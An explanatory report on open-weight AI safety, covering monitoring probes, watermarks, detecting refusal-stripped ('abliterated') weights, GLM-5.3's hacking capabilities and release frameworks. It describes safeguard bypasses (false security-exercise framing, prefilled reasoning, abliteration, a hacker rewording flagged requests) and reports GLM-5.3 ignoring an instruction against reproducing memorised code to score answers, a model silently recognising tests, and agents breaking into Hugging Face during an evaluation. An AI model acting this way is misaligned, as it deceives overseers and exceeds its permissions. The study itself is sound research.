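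*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability researchers have shifted towards this kind of work. Operators have mostly relied on reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text, but Lindsey's team does not yet consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

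One such tool is the natural language autoencoder, introduced in May 2026 by Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. It consists of two language models. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, so the description has to carry information about the activation. Training doesn't require the description to be true or even readable, which is a reason for caution. Still, in an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the tool revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this, and the researchers confirmed these cases with other methods.

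The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood.

### Who decides whether a monitor runs

A probe that monitors for misuse works when the person running the model isn't the person misusing it. Anthropic and Google run their own models, so a customer who wants help with an attack can't switch the probe off. Someone who misuses a downloaded model on a private machine also runs it, and can leave out even a perfect probe. Better monitoring therefore mainly protects against misuse of closed models and of open-weight models that a company hosts for others.

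A hosting company can monitor its customers much as a closed-model developer does, using tools that already exist. Kramár and colleagues also tested their probe designs on public data and found that one common type did very well when the test data resembled the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released autoencoders for popular open models, along with the code used to train them. But no host of open-weight models seems to have published error rates from its own traffic, so the best evidence that such monitoring works still comes from closed models.

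There are also reasons to expect somewhat worse results. An attacker can study an identical private copy of the host's model, which nobody could do with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A probe also fits one particular set of weights, so a host that lets customers upload modified models has to check whether the probe still works on each one and may need to retrain it.

One host's monitor cannot stop a customer from taking the same weights to a less careful host. This matters less for the largest models, because few people can run them privately and only so many companies rent out the necessary computers. If the main hosts all monitored their traffic, they would cover a good share of the use of those models, but hardly any of the use of a model that fits on a laptop.

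A business that builds an open-weight model into a product is in a better position to monitor it, since it usually wants to know when users abuse the model or when an agent cheats on a task. It might not monitor at all if probes cost more.

### Tracing a modified model to its origin

After release, a developer can't monitor private use of its model but may be able to recognise a copy that turns up. Some developers could add a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model. A watermark in the software that generates text is easy to leave out. More durable watermarks are built into the weights, either as an unusual behaviour that a specific input triggers or as a faint pattern of noise across the parameters.

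Casper and colleagues cite tests in which ordinary changes such as compression, fine-tuning and merging with another model made current watermarks for attributing content undetectable. Some patterns in the parameters survive much more modification, but they still fail against distillation, in which someone trains a new model on the old one's outputs, or against several kinds of modification combined. Casper and colleagues also reviewed the reports for the ten most downloaded model families and found that none mentioned any method for tracing models.

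Researchers can also trace an unmarked model by comparing its weights with those of other models. Statistical tests can determine whether two models were trained independently, and other methods have reconstructed family trees of models from their weights alone. Testing one pair takes little compute, but mapping a whole platform takes far more, because n models form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, or about 4.5 million for 3,000 models. A platform that only wants to know which well-known model an upload came from could find out with a few dozen comparisons per upload. Existing methods work poorly on merged or distilled models, and when people deliberately hide where a model came from.

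A developer might instead want to prove how it made a model, for instance that it left hazardous documents out of the training data. Cryptographers have designed proofs that would let outsiders verify this without seeing the data. Producing such a proof for a model with billions of parameters and trillions of training tokens currently takes far too much computation. If that changed, buyers and regulators would no longer have to take a developer's word about its filtering.

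All of these methods provide information after the fact. A platform or a court could act on it, but the copy itself keeps working.

### Detecting edited weights

A user can easily check whether a file is the developer's original. The developer publishes a checksum, a short code calculated from the file, and the user calculates the code for their own copy and compares the two. A mismatch means the file has changed, but many harmless changes, such as conversion to a compressed format, also cause mismatches.

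Someone who has the original weights can find out more by subtracting them from the suspect copy. Abliteration with a single direction changes a weight matrix W by

W′ − W = −r̂ r̂ᵀ W

Every column of this difference is a multiple of r̂, which makes the difference a rank-1 matrix. For the column (2, 4) in the earlier example, the multiple is −4.4. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights would almost never produce a rank-1 difference, and certainly not one with the same direction in layer after layer.

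This check would probably work well against the simplest edits and poorly against others. An ARA edit need not have a low rank, and later training or compression can blur the pattern. Low-rank adapters also leave a low-rank difference, and most people train them for harmless purposes. The tester has to run a modified model on harmful requests to learn whether it still refuses. Casper and colleagues describe how platforms that host very large numbers of models already struggle to identify those that break their rules, and they list efficient evaluation of thousands of models as an unsolved problem. No one seems to have published a measurement of how reliably stripped models can be identified from their weights alone.

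### Tying a monitor to the weights or the hardware

A developer could try to train the monitor into the model, for example by teaching the model to add a warning whenever it helps with something dangerous. Fine-tuning could remove this behaviour, as it can other trained behaviours. Even if the behaviour survived, only the user would see the warning when the model runs on a private machine.

Other proposals keep some control away from the user. In a split deployment, the developer publishes most of the layers and keeps the rest on its own server. The user's computer has to send activations to the server for every token, so the developer could run a probe on them. Casper and colleagues report that attackers can easily reconstruct the missing part of a small model. Little is known about how much harder this is for a large model. The constant communication also slows the model down.

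Hardware locking ties a model to particular secure chips that check whether they are allowed to run it. In principle, a developer could use this to let the model run only alongside its monitor. Software companies already use similar locks, but Casper and colleagues see the need for specialised hardware as a serious obstacle and expect the method to be useful for safety only in niche cases. A third proposal is to publish the model in encrypted form and require users to go through the developer to encrypt each input. Current systems can do this for models with tens of millions of parameters, about a thousandth the size of a mid-sized open-weight model.

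Under any of these arrangements, users can't run the whole model independently, so it isn't an open-weight release in the usual sense. Casper and colleagues therefore discuss them as possible stages before a full release, when a developer can still watch how people use the model and change its plans.

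## Who has gained in practice, attackers or defenders

Evidence about who has benefited from open weights is patchy because developers can't see what people do with models they run on their own machines. It comes mostly from platforms that host modified models, laboratories that test them, and news reports of attacks. This evidence is also relevant to an older dispute over whether interpretability researchers should have published the refusal direction.

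### The argument over publication

Arditi and colleagues defended publishing their method in the ethics statement of their 2024 paper. They argued that fine-tuning could already remove refusals. They also wrote that the risk of misuse might be fairly low for the models of the time but could soon become significant, so researchers and policymakers needed to agree on how fragile the safeguards were. On this view, attackers got a slightly more convenient method, while everyone else learned not to rely on refusals in a model that anyone can download.

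The case against publication is that a programmer can turn the method into a tool for people who could never have followed the paper. The figures from 10a Labs fit this argument, since the number of newly stripped models per month nearly quadrupled after an automated tool appeared in late 2025. But the tool appeared more than a year after the paper, when developers were also releasing more and better open-weight models, so it may not explain the whole increase.

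Refusals would have been easy to remove without the paper, since Qi and colleagues had already used ten examples to undo much of a model's safety training in 2023. Rimsky and colleagues had also used the paper's central idea that December. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, they made a model refuse more or less often by adding a vector calculated from differences between activations. Someone else would probably have found the weight edit before long.

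*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to judge such cases. Publishing a software flaw often favours defence because the software's maker can fix it, but the paper argues against assuming the same of AI research. Much depends on whether attackers would have found the result anyway and whether defenders can use it. Attackers would probably have found the refusal direction anyway, which favours publication, but defenders could make only limited use of it because no fix could reach the copies of Llama 3 that people had already downloaded.

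Developers could still use the finding to protect later models, and researchers have since built about ten defences on it. But more than a year after the paper came out, most developers had not visibly used the finding. Casper and colleagues reviewed the technical reports for ten popular model families of 2025 and found no mention of training to resist tampering.

In *Should We Publish Mechanistic Interpretability Research?* (2023), Hobbhahn and Chan worried mainly that interpretability would speed up AI progress in general. They thought there was no general answer to the title's question, but recommended that researchers first share the riskier findings with a small group of trusted people. This delay helps if the trusted people can prepare a fix, which they probably could not have done in 2024. ReFAT, one of the first defences to train a model under ablation, appeared within months of the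 2024 paper, but an automated tool later broke it almost completely.

Arditi is less certain now than he was in his paper. "I honestly feel a bit torn," he told Stokel-Walker (2026) for *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, an article on the news site Transformer. According to *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of that article, Arditi would like a middle way between models that their developers fully control and models with almost no restrictions, with researchers looking for ways to let people customise a model without removing all its safeguards.

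Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops an automated tool for removing refusals, calls safety training "censorship". He told Stokel-Walker that abliteration turns a model into "an answering machine" and does nothing else. According to 何, he also claims that most of the demand comes from legitimate research. That may be true, but he has no obvious way of knowing, because platforms don't ask people why they download a model. Catherine Flick, a professor of ethics and games technology, thinks the possible benefits of models with their refusals removed don't justify the risks, since nobody can control a model after its release.

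People who could not have removed a model's refusals themselves have gained in large part because programmers automated the method and platforms host the modified models.

### Modified models on Hugging Face

Stokel-Walker reports that in July 2026 Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". 10a Labs had counted 3,471 up to March, but most of the difference probably comes from different counting methods. At the rate 10a Labs measured, four more months would have added about 1,350 models, for a total of roughly 4,800. 10a Labs also counted repackaged copies separately, whereas a search by tag may include them.

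Neither figure measures misuse. Uploaders choose their own tags, so some tagged models may still refuse many requests, and some models that refuse nothing may be untagged. Some of these models may have hardly any users, and others may have many harmless users.

Hugging Face's content policy prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with all of these, but its maker may not have designed it for any of them. The platform therefore has to judge the maker's purpose, often with only the maker's own description of the model as evidence.

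Hugging Face has applied this rule unevenly. In early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyber operations. In November the same uploader still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the platform, with a claimed refusal rate of 7.5% on harmful requests. Users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other uploaders openly marketed models for attacks. One described its GLM-5.3 derivative as built for offensive cybersecurity and said tests had produced working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one such model and left others.

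If Hugging Face removes models mainly because of how they are described, an uploader can avoid removal by giving the same file a blander name. The platform could test how each model behaves instead, but testing thousands of models is expensive, and a test that flags models for not refusing requests would also flag ones that people use for research or fiction.

Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering the stripped model to everyone is a different matter. However, models as large as GLM-5.3 need data-centre hardware, so people who could not have made the edit may also struggle to run the result.

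A start-up called Abliteration sells the modified model as a product, so its customers don't need that hardware. On 31 August 2026, days after Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, the company launched a version with the refusals removed, according to 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026). The company described its method as orthogonalisation, the weight edit that Arditi and colleagues introduced, and said the model kept its reasoning, programming and agent skills. The intended uses include offensive cyber work, authorised attacks on a customer's own systems (red teaming), and tests of AI agents. The company keeps a few restrictions of its own, which stop its models from writing child sexual abuse material or text about self-harm.

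The product seems aimed at developers who find closed models such as Anthropic's Fable 5 too cautious. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, objected that US companies were commercialising dangerous capabilities without oversight. Ejaaz Amahadeen, an investor and podcast host, feared a grey market in jailbroken models. A seller that runs the model on its own servers could watch for misuse, as other hosting companies can. If it doesn't watch, its customers get the privacy of a downloaded model without needing the hardware or skill to run one.

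### How capable GLM-5.3 is

GLM-5.3 is the best test so far of what happens when people can remove the safeguards from a model with serious hacking skills. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai deliberately trained those skills by letting the model practise in controlled environments, then delayed publishing the weights for two weeks while it worked on safety. Because the model already has the skills, an attacker doesn't have to supply expert training data, which is usually what makes it hard to teach a model something dangerous.

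Anthropic, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the security company Irregular published tests of the model in September and October 2026. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the Anthropic and CAISI tests, and *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Irregular's.

| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Comparison |
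|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Complete exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine (ExploitBench) | 50 of 410 attempts | Claude Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Taking full control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Claude Mythos Preview: 6% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Irregular | Multistage attacks on simulated networks | 3 of 13 scenarios | Irregular's best result for an open-weight model |

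*An exploit is code that uses a flaw to make a program do what the attacker wants.*

Anthropic's and CAISI's results on ExploitBench look contradictory because the two organisations scored GLM-5.3 differently and compared it with different models. Anthropic counted complete exploits across all attempts, while CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task and gave credit for partial success. Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, which it had announced in April, and CAISI compared it with the best US models available in September. CAISI put GLM-5.3 about four months behind those models, which is consistent with it being roughly level with Mythos Preview.

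The gap between 50 and 56 successes is too small to show which model is better. The difference is 1.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 4.6 points if the attempts are independent. On the second test, Anthropic considered it significant that GLM-5.3 succeeded at all, since its predecessor GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero. But GLM-5.3 succeeded only four times. If it and GLM-5.2 were equally capable, all four successes would still come from GLM-5.3 about one time in 16.

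In one of Anthropic's less formal trials, a researcher had GLM-5.3 search a popular browser for flaws for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files from a visitor's computer. In another, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working series of exploits in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention. At Z.ai's prices, that run would have cost $20.40.

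Vonk points out that Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so it benefits commercially if customers and governments come to see downloadable models as dangerous. Vonk also notes that Anthropic's report ends by asking governments to test GLM-5.3's successors. But outside evidence supports the report's findings about the model's capabilities. CAISI called GLM-5.3 "the most cyber-capable open-weight model released to date". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, reports that the research organisation Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from Firefox users.

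Memorisation may have inflated GLM-5.3's scores. In a separate test, Irregular hid new vulnerabilities in open-source code and asked the model to find them. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original program can detect what was changed, but it can't do this with a private program it has never seen. Irregular had already found that closed models also rely on memorised code, so their scores may be inflated too. Memorisation doesn't explain how GLM-5.3 found previously unknown flaws in browsers.

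### Bypass by prompting and by editing

Anthropic's study, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), also tested GLM-5.3's safeguards. Three simple techniques bypassed them between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, and only one of them edits the model.

| Method | What the attacker needs to control | GLM-5.3 complied | Claude through Anthropic's API |
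|---|---|---|---|
| Telling the model it is taking part in a security exercise | The prompt | 64% | Refused |
| Writing the start of the model's reasoning | The model's output | 92% | The API does not allow it |
| Abliteration | The weights | 100% | The weights are not public |

*Anthropic ran each variant 50 times. Figures as given by Vonk.*

Fasano and colleagues contrast these results with those for Claude, against which the attacks did not succeed. The contrast fairly describes what a customer can do with each model, but it only partly compares their safety training. Claude resisted the first method, while Anthropic's control of the API ruled out the other two. The test therefore doesn't show how well Claude would hold up if its weights were public.

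Compliance was only 8 percentage points higher with abliteration than with writing the start of the model's reasoning, a difference of about 4 runs in 50. Someone with a private copy can do either, and the second takes no knowledge of the model's internals. In Irregular's test, the model with its official weights refused none of the 13 attack scenarios, which suggests that an attacker may sometimes need neither method. gpt-oss had also never refused the cybersecurity tasks in OpenAI's worst-case tests.

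In Anthropic's tests, the official GLM-5.3 refused more than 90% of plainly harmful requests, while the abliterated version refused only 2% to 12% and did no worse on science questions. Irregular's result probably differs because of how the testers presented the task. A technical step in a simulated network looks much more like ordinary security work than a direct request to attack a hospital does. Editing therefore helps attackers most with blunt requests. It also means they don't have to invent a convincing story for every task, which matters when they run many agents unattended.

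Anthropic spent about 2,200 hours of processor time on the edit, worth roughly $4,400, and estimated that an experienced team would need about 600 hours and $1,200. The tester who fine-tuned Kimi K2.5 spent less than $500 on computing. The models differ, so this doesn't prove that fine-tuning is cheaper, but it gives no sign that knowing the refusal direction saves an attacker money on the largest models. An organised criminal group could easily afford any of these sums. Modified versions of GLM-5.3 were online within days.

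### Recorded attacks

Security researchers expected harm before GLM-5.3 existed. In June, Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was making advanced hacking much cheaper and easier to obtain. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that agents running on private machines could transform cybercrime because they help with many parts of it at once. One person could manage a team of hacking agents as they break into a network, stay there and spread.

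By 6 October, more than a month after the release of GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, takes this from *The cyber risk discourse is broken*, a post by Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects and has long supported open models. Lambert argued that people who warned about open weights had in effect predicted severe damage to computer infrastructure, and that this testable prediction looked likely to fail. He thought the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Mythos Preview had leaked in April. He expected more incidents, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden change.

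Within weeks, a burst of bad news followed that some people called "Black October". Researchers disclosed critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including GitLab, and the cryptocurrency exchange Binance suspended withdrawals after a suspected theft. On 30 October, Lambert largely stood by his post but said he was "nervous about it". He conceded that "fine" was perhaps the wrong word for a period in which the whole software industry would have to change how it works, at considerable cost.

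These events don't settle the argument. A disclosure means that someone has found a flaw and made it public, often so that users will fix it, so a rise in disclosures could mean that defenders are searching harder. But attackers can also write an exploit for a published flaw and use it on anyone slow to install the fix. In Anthropic's ExploitBench test, which measured the ability to write such exploits, GLM-5.3 succeeded about one time in eight.

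The list of incidents had grown by the end of November. In *Cybersecurity Monday*, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) put Binance's loss at $6.34 billion and listed breaches at the password manager 1Password and several AI companies. They name no AI model that attackers used. They also include an outage at Microsoft and a halt to US flights after a router upgrade, but don't describe either as an attack. Their list is evidence of a bad few weeks for computer systems, but it provides little evidence about open weights.

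The lack of attribution is weaker evidence than it looks, because misuse of closed models is easier to document. Anthropic can read its own logs and has published reports on criminals and spies who used Claude. Saxe cites two of these reports, one about an extortion campaign and one about espionage, as examples of what private models might soon do. An attacker who runs GLM-5.3 on rented or stolen computers leaves no log with any AI company, and the victim usually can't tell which model wrote the malicious code. Misuse of open-weight models could therefore be fairly common without anyone documenting it.

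People would notice harm on the scale that Lambert had in mind, such as attackers shutting down power grids or hospitals across a country, even if they could not name the model. The record up to early December is therefore reasonable evidence against an immediate catastrophe, but poor evidence about ordinary crime such as fraud and ransomware, which is easier to miss. The record also covers only about three months since the release of GLM-5.3's weights, and attackers may need time to build a model into their operations.

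Serious incidents also happen when weights are kept private. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation, though no one had downloaded or edited a model.

### Use by defenders and researchers

The largest documented gain for defenders came from a closed model. Before GLM-5.3 existed, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing. Fasano and colleagues say these organisations found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Nobody has published a comparable total for any open-weight model.

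Open weights mainly widen access to this kind of work. A small company or volunteer project that Anthropic did not select can use GLM-5.3 to search its own code on its own hardware, without sending the code to anyone. An article on traeai describes the model as a cheaper way to scan for hidden bugs. Z.ai also launched OpenVuln, a service that uses GLM-5.3 to check collections of code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic's trial had some defensive value too, because Anthropic told the browser's maintainer about the flaws the model found.

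Lambert thinks open models provide some balance between attack and defence. They give both sides the same ability to find flaws, but an attacker needs only one unfixed flaw, while a defender has to check each finding, write a fix and get users to install it. Lambert cites a Wall Street Journal report that cyber incident responders were already under strain in October. Lambert sees this as how the system should work, but the strain also suggests that the shortage is in repair, which better bug-finding alone does not solve. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that governments should concentrate on securing their own and private systems, because keeping dangerous models from bad actors is "an unwinnable battle".

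It is less clear that defenders need models without refusals. According to 何, Woodward accepts that such models are effective tools for professionals who investigate vulnerabilities, though he worries about their free distribution. Security staff often have to write an exploit to prove that a flaw is real, and a cautious closed model may refuse to help. But the official GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's attack tasks, though it failed most of them, so a security team might seldom need to remove its refusals.

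Defenders also need a model that follows instructions. When Irregular told GLM-5.3 not to reproduce code from memory, the model repeatedly did so anyway and used the code to reach correct answers. According to Pogorelec, the company advises organisations to test how reliably such a model keeps to its restrictions before giving it more access. An agent that ignores a rule in a test might also probe systems it has no permission to probe, which attackers have less reason to worry about.

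Researchers have made good use of models stripped of their refusals, mostly ones they stripped themselves. OpenAI removed the refusals from gpt-oss before deciding whether to release it, and Anthropic did the same to GLM-5.3 to find out how much protection its refusals provided. Nearly every defence against ablation was designed from or tested against attempts to remove refusals. This work needs open weights and published methods, but it rarely needs a public collection of thousands of ready-made stripped models. Young's comparison is an exception, because without the stripped versions that other people had uploaded, he would have overestimated how well the newer models resisted refusal removal.

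## What the balance means for decisions to release weights

Copies of GLM-5.3 with its refusals removed were online within days, so it makes sense to judge a release by what the model can do without its safeguards. Refusals still prevent some accidents and casual misuse, but a developer shouldn't rely on them when deciding whether a dangerous capability is safe to publish.

Tse and colleagues follow this rule in their November 2026 framework. They would assess an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced user could get out of it through fine-tuning, and a closed model as its customers use it, with monitoring and refusals in place. Two models with identical capabilities can therefore fall on opposite sides of the same limit, because the host of the closed one can still suspend a customer who misuses it. The framework doesn't quantify this difference, and Tse and colleagues note that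 nobody has set risk thresholds specifically for open-weight models.

### Tests with the safeguards still on

Official tests don't always follow the rule. When CAISI, the US government's testing centre, assessed GLM-5.2 in July 2026, it left every model's trained-in refusals active and did not test any version with them removed (*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2*, 2026). CAISI calls its safeguard results a lower bound because they measure only how easily people can misuse the model through prompts.

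This matters more in some subjects than others. GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI gave it ten exploit-writing tasks, so refusals probably didn't lower the estimate that put its hacking skills level with those of Claude Opus 4.6. It refused most of 30 requests with an openly malicious purpose, and well-known jailbreak prompts often made its answers less detailed. But abliteration removes this kind of refusal, so the result offers little reassurance about a downloaded copy.

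In biology, CAISI recorded how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right. These results can't show how much a stripped GLM-5.2 would help someone working on a pathogen. OpenAI addressed that question for its own model, gpt-oss, through worst-case fine-tuning.

Outsiders can test a model before its weights are released, even on a short timetable. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the best US models, and completed the attack once in ten tries. In 41 other tasks, it never produced an exploit that could run an attacker's code, while the best models succeeded in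 20 on average. Its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this work. The assessment doesn't give a score at which Moonshot should have kept the weights private, so Moonshot had to decide for itself what the results meant.

### Marginal risk and its baseline

Marginal risk can be written as the difference between the expected harm, H, with and without the release:

marginal risk = H(release) − H(no release)

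Suppose attackers succeed in 8 of every 100 attempts with the best tools they can already get, and would succeed in 10 with a new open-weight model. The release adds 2 successes per 100 attempts, even if attackers use the new model in all 10 successful attempts. If an equally good and cheap open model is already available, the release adds no successes.

How much risk an open release adds depends heavily on what attackers can already use. A closed model might be able to complete 20 of 100 attempted attacks, and an open model 10. If the closed model's host blocks most misuse, attackers can't rely on that model, so its existence is a poor reason to release the open one. If the host blocks very little, the open model adds much less risk.

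In at least one case, closed models blocked very little. *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a hacker in Ethiopia who used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 to break into at least 14 companies. He told the models he had permission to test the systems. In more than 1,000 sessions, Opus 4.5 flagged nine violations of its usage policy and GPT-5.2 flagged one. Each time, he reworded the request and carried on. One case doesn't show how often this works, and the companies may have improved their monitoring since. But a developer that compares its model with a perfectly guarded closed one will overestimate the marginal risk of release.

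An open-weight model can also add risk by being cheaper to run, even if it is no more capable than existing models. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study, the UK AI Security Institute had models attack the same simulated network that Kimi K3 was later tested on. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, but a full run cost an estimated $46 instead of $85. DeepSeek V4-Pro didn't get as far, but it cost $1.19 per run, so an attacker could run it about 70 times for the price of one Opus run.

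Tse and colleagues use marginal risk to decide how closely to examine a model. A release that surpasses the best closed models needs the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continued monitoring. One that matches them needs standard tests, and one well below them needs only simpler checks. This is a reasonable way to allocate limited testing effort, but if closed models improve quickly, an open model can be well behind them and still be more dangerous than anything people could download a year earlier. Tse and colleagues partly address this by also requiring a worst-case test and asking developers to check periodically whether many small increases in risk have added up to a large one.

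### Whom a removal cost deters

Some developers hope to reduce the risk of a release by making safeguards expensive to remove. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a new open-weight model, and the amounts they are willing to pay to remove its safeguards are spread evenly from $0 to $10,000. If removal costs c dollars, the share of people it deters is

c / 10,000

Out of 1,000 people, a cost of $100 deters 10, or 1%, and a cost of $5,000 deters 500, or half. The $4,400 that Anthropic spent abliterating GLM-5.3 would deter 44%.

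These figures assume that everyone removes the safeguards themselves. If one person posts a modified copy, the others can download it for free, and the removal cost deters almost nobody. When removal costs $5,000, 500 people are willing to pay. Even if each of them has only a 1% chance of sharing their modified copy, the chance that nobody shares one is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. At $9,900, only ten people would pay, and the chance that a copy gets out falls to about 10%. The cost therefore has to deter nearly everyone from removing the safeguards before it keeps most people from getting a modified copy. The cost needed is probably higher still, because hobbyists and companies with no plans to misuse a model also publish modified copies.

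The example leaves out the cost of running the model. If renting the necessary hardware costs $2,000, people still have to pay that even when the download is free, and that expense would deter 200 of the 1,000. For the largest models, the cost of hardware may be a bigger obstacle than the safeguards.

The even spread of budgets is also made up. Organised groups with the most harmful plans may well be willing to pay the most. A cost of $5,000 would then stop half the people but much less than half the harm.

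### Options for the weights

A developer can't undo a release, so waiting has some value when the evidence is unclear. The developer also has several choices between publishing immediately and never publishing.

| Option | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate full release | Everyone can use, study and adapt the model at once | Defenders have no time to prepare |
| Delayed release | Selected defenders can find and fix flaws first | The protection ends when the weights come out |
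| Hosted or staged access | The developer can monitor users, suspend them or withdraw the model | Users can't run the model privately |
| Release with knowledge filtered out | Removing refusals doesn't restore what the model never learned | Attackers can supply the missing knowledge, and filtering may not suit hacking |
| Withholding | The developer keeps full control | Most people lose the benefits, and a rival may publish a similar model |

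Tse and colleagues match these options to three zones. In the green zone, the risk is broadly acceptable even after someone maliciously fine-tunes the model, so the developer can publish the weights. In the yellow zone, the developer should use staged or restricted access, and in the red zone it should suspend the release. The boundaries depend partly on how well society can cope, so a model that is too risky now might be safe to publish once defenders are better prepared.

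The framework leaves much of this to the developer's judgement, and Z.ai, one of the two organisations that wrote it, is a developer. The framework presents the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice. It says that Z.ai published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations, but it doesn't give the results or place the model in a zone.

#### Delaying the weights

In mid-August 2026, Z.ai announced a two-week delay in releasing GLM-5.3's weights. It first let selected security partners use the model in controlled environments, then opened wider access through its API, and finally published the weights. Axios reports that Z.ai acknowledged it would have no control over the model after publishing them.

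Two weeks is short compared with the lag of 4 to 7 months AISI estimated for cyber skills. For open-weight models released between January and September 2025, the lag was 6 to 10 months. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. On the simulated network, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because it used fewer simulations and because a model with the necessary hacking skills may still stall there if it plans badly over long periods. The researchers also made little effort to get the best out of the open models, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

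The study could not show whether open models would catch up as quickly with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought unusually large improvements in April. CAISI later estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind, which suggests that at least one open model caught up that quickly.

AISI describes the lag as time for defenders to use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before similar skills become available without safeguards. A two-week delay lengthens a lag of four to seven months by about 7 to 12%. It may be worth more to partners who had no access to an equally capable closed model. But the delay could only help if they used it to repair software. Any work on GLM-5.3's refusals in those two weeks did little about the later copies with the refusals removed.

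#### Hosted and staged access

Thinking Machines Lab proposes giving a limited group access through an API first, then opening monitored access to the public, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. Between these stages, the developer can offer hosted fine-tuning, which lets customers adapt the model while the weights stay on the developer's servers. This permits more misuse than ordinary API access, since customers can train the model to stop refusing requests, but the developer can still monitor them and cut them off. Thinking Machines Lab sells hosted fine-tuning, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

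Staged access can also give defenders a head start in building their own tools. The team that won a US government competition for AI systems that repair software had fine-tuned a model to find and fix vulnerabilities. Some safety research also needs white-box access, which the developer could grant to vetted researchers first. Thinking Machines Lab admits it hasn't worked out what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

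Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, also want openness to depend on demonstrated safety. For the most capable models, they suggest letting only verified researchers download the weights, much as medical databases restrict who can use patients' data. Other researchers could experiment with the model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that doesn't give them the weights.

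The sandbox is probably the safer of these two ideas. If 1,000 researchers download the weights and each has a 0.1% chance of leaking them, through carelessness or theft, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A leaked copy would be as hard to recall as a published one. Verified downloads make more sense for small groups, or for a model whose developer expects to publish it soon.

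#### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Filtering training data can make full release safer where the danger depends on specialised facts, as *Deep Ignorance* showed for biology. Thinking Machines Lab thinks some dangerous skills may not emerge unless a developer trains for them, but considers it an open question whether a capable model could work out the missing facts by general reasoning. If it could, a filter that works today might fail on a much stronger model trained on the same data.

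A simpler way to limit hacking misuse is to leave out the training that Z.ai deliberately gave GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities. The model would probably still learn some hacking from training on ordinary programming, and it would be less useful to defenders. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them of high or critical severity. A developer could release the weights of a general model and offer the version with extra security training only as a hosted service.

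#### Withholding

Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous to publish in any form. But without common standards, one developer's decision to withhold a model protects people only until another publishes something similar. They give the example of Claude Opus 4, a closed model that Anthropic warned might help people make weapons of mass destruction. Within months, an updated version of DeepSeek's open-weight R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks. Those benchmarks don't measure help with weapons, so the two models may not have been equally dangerous.

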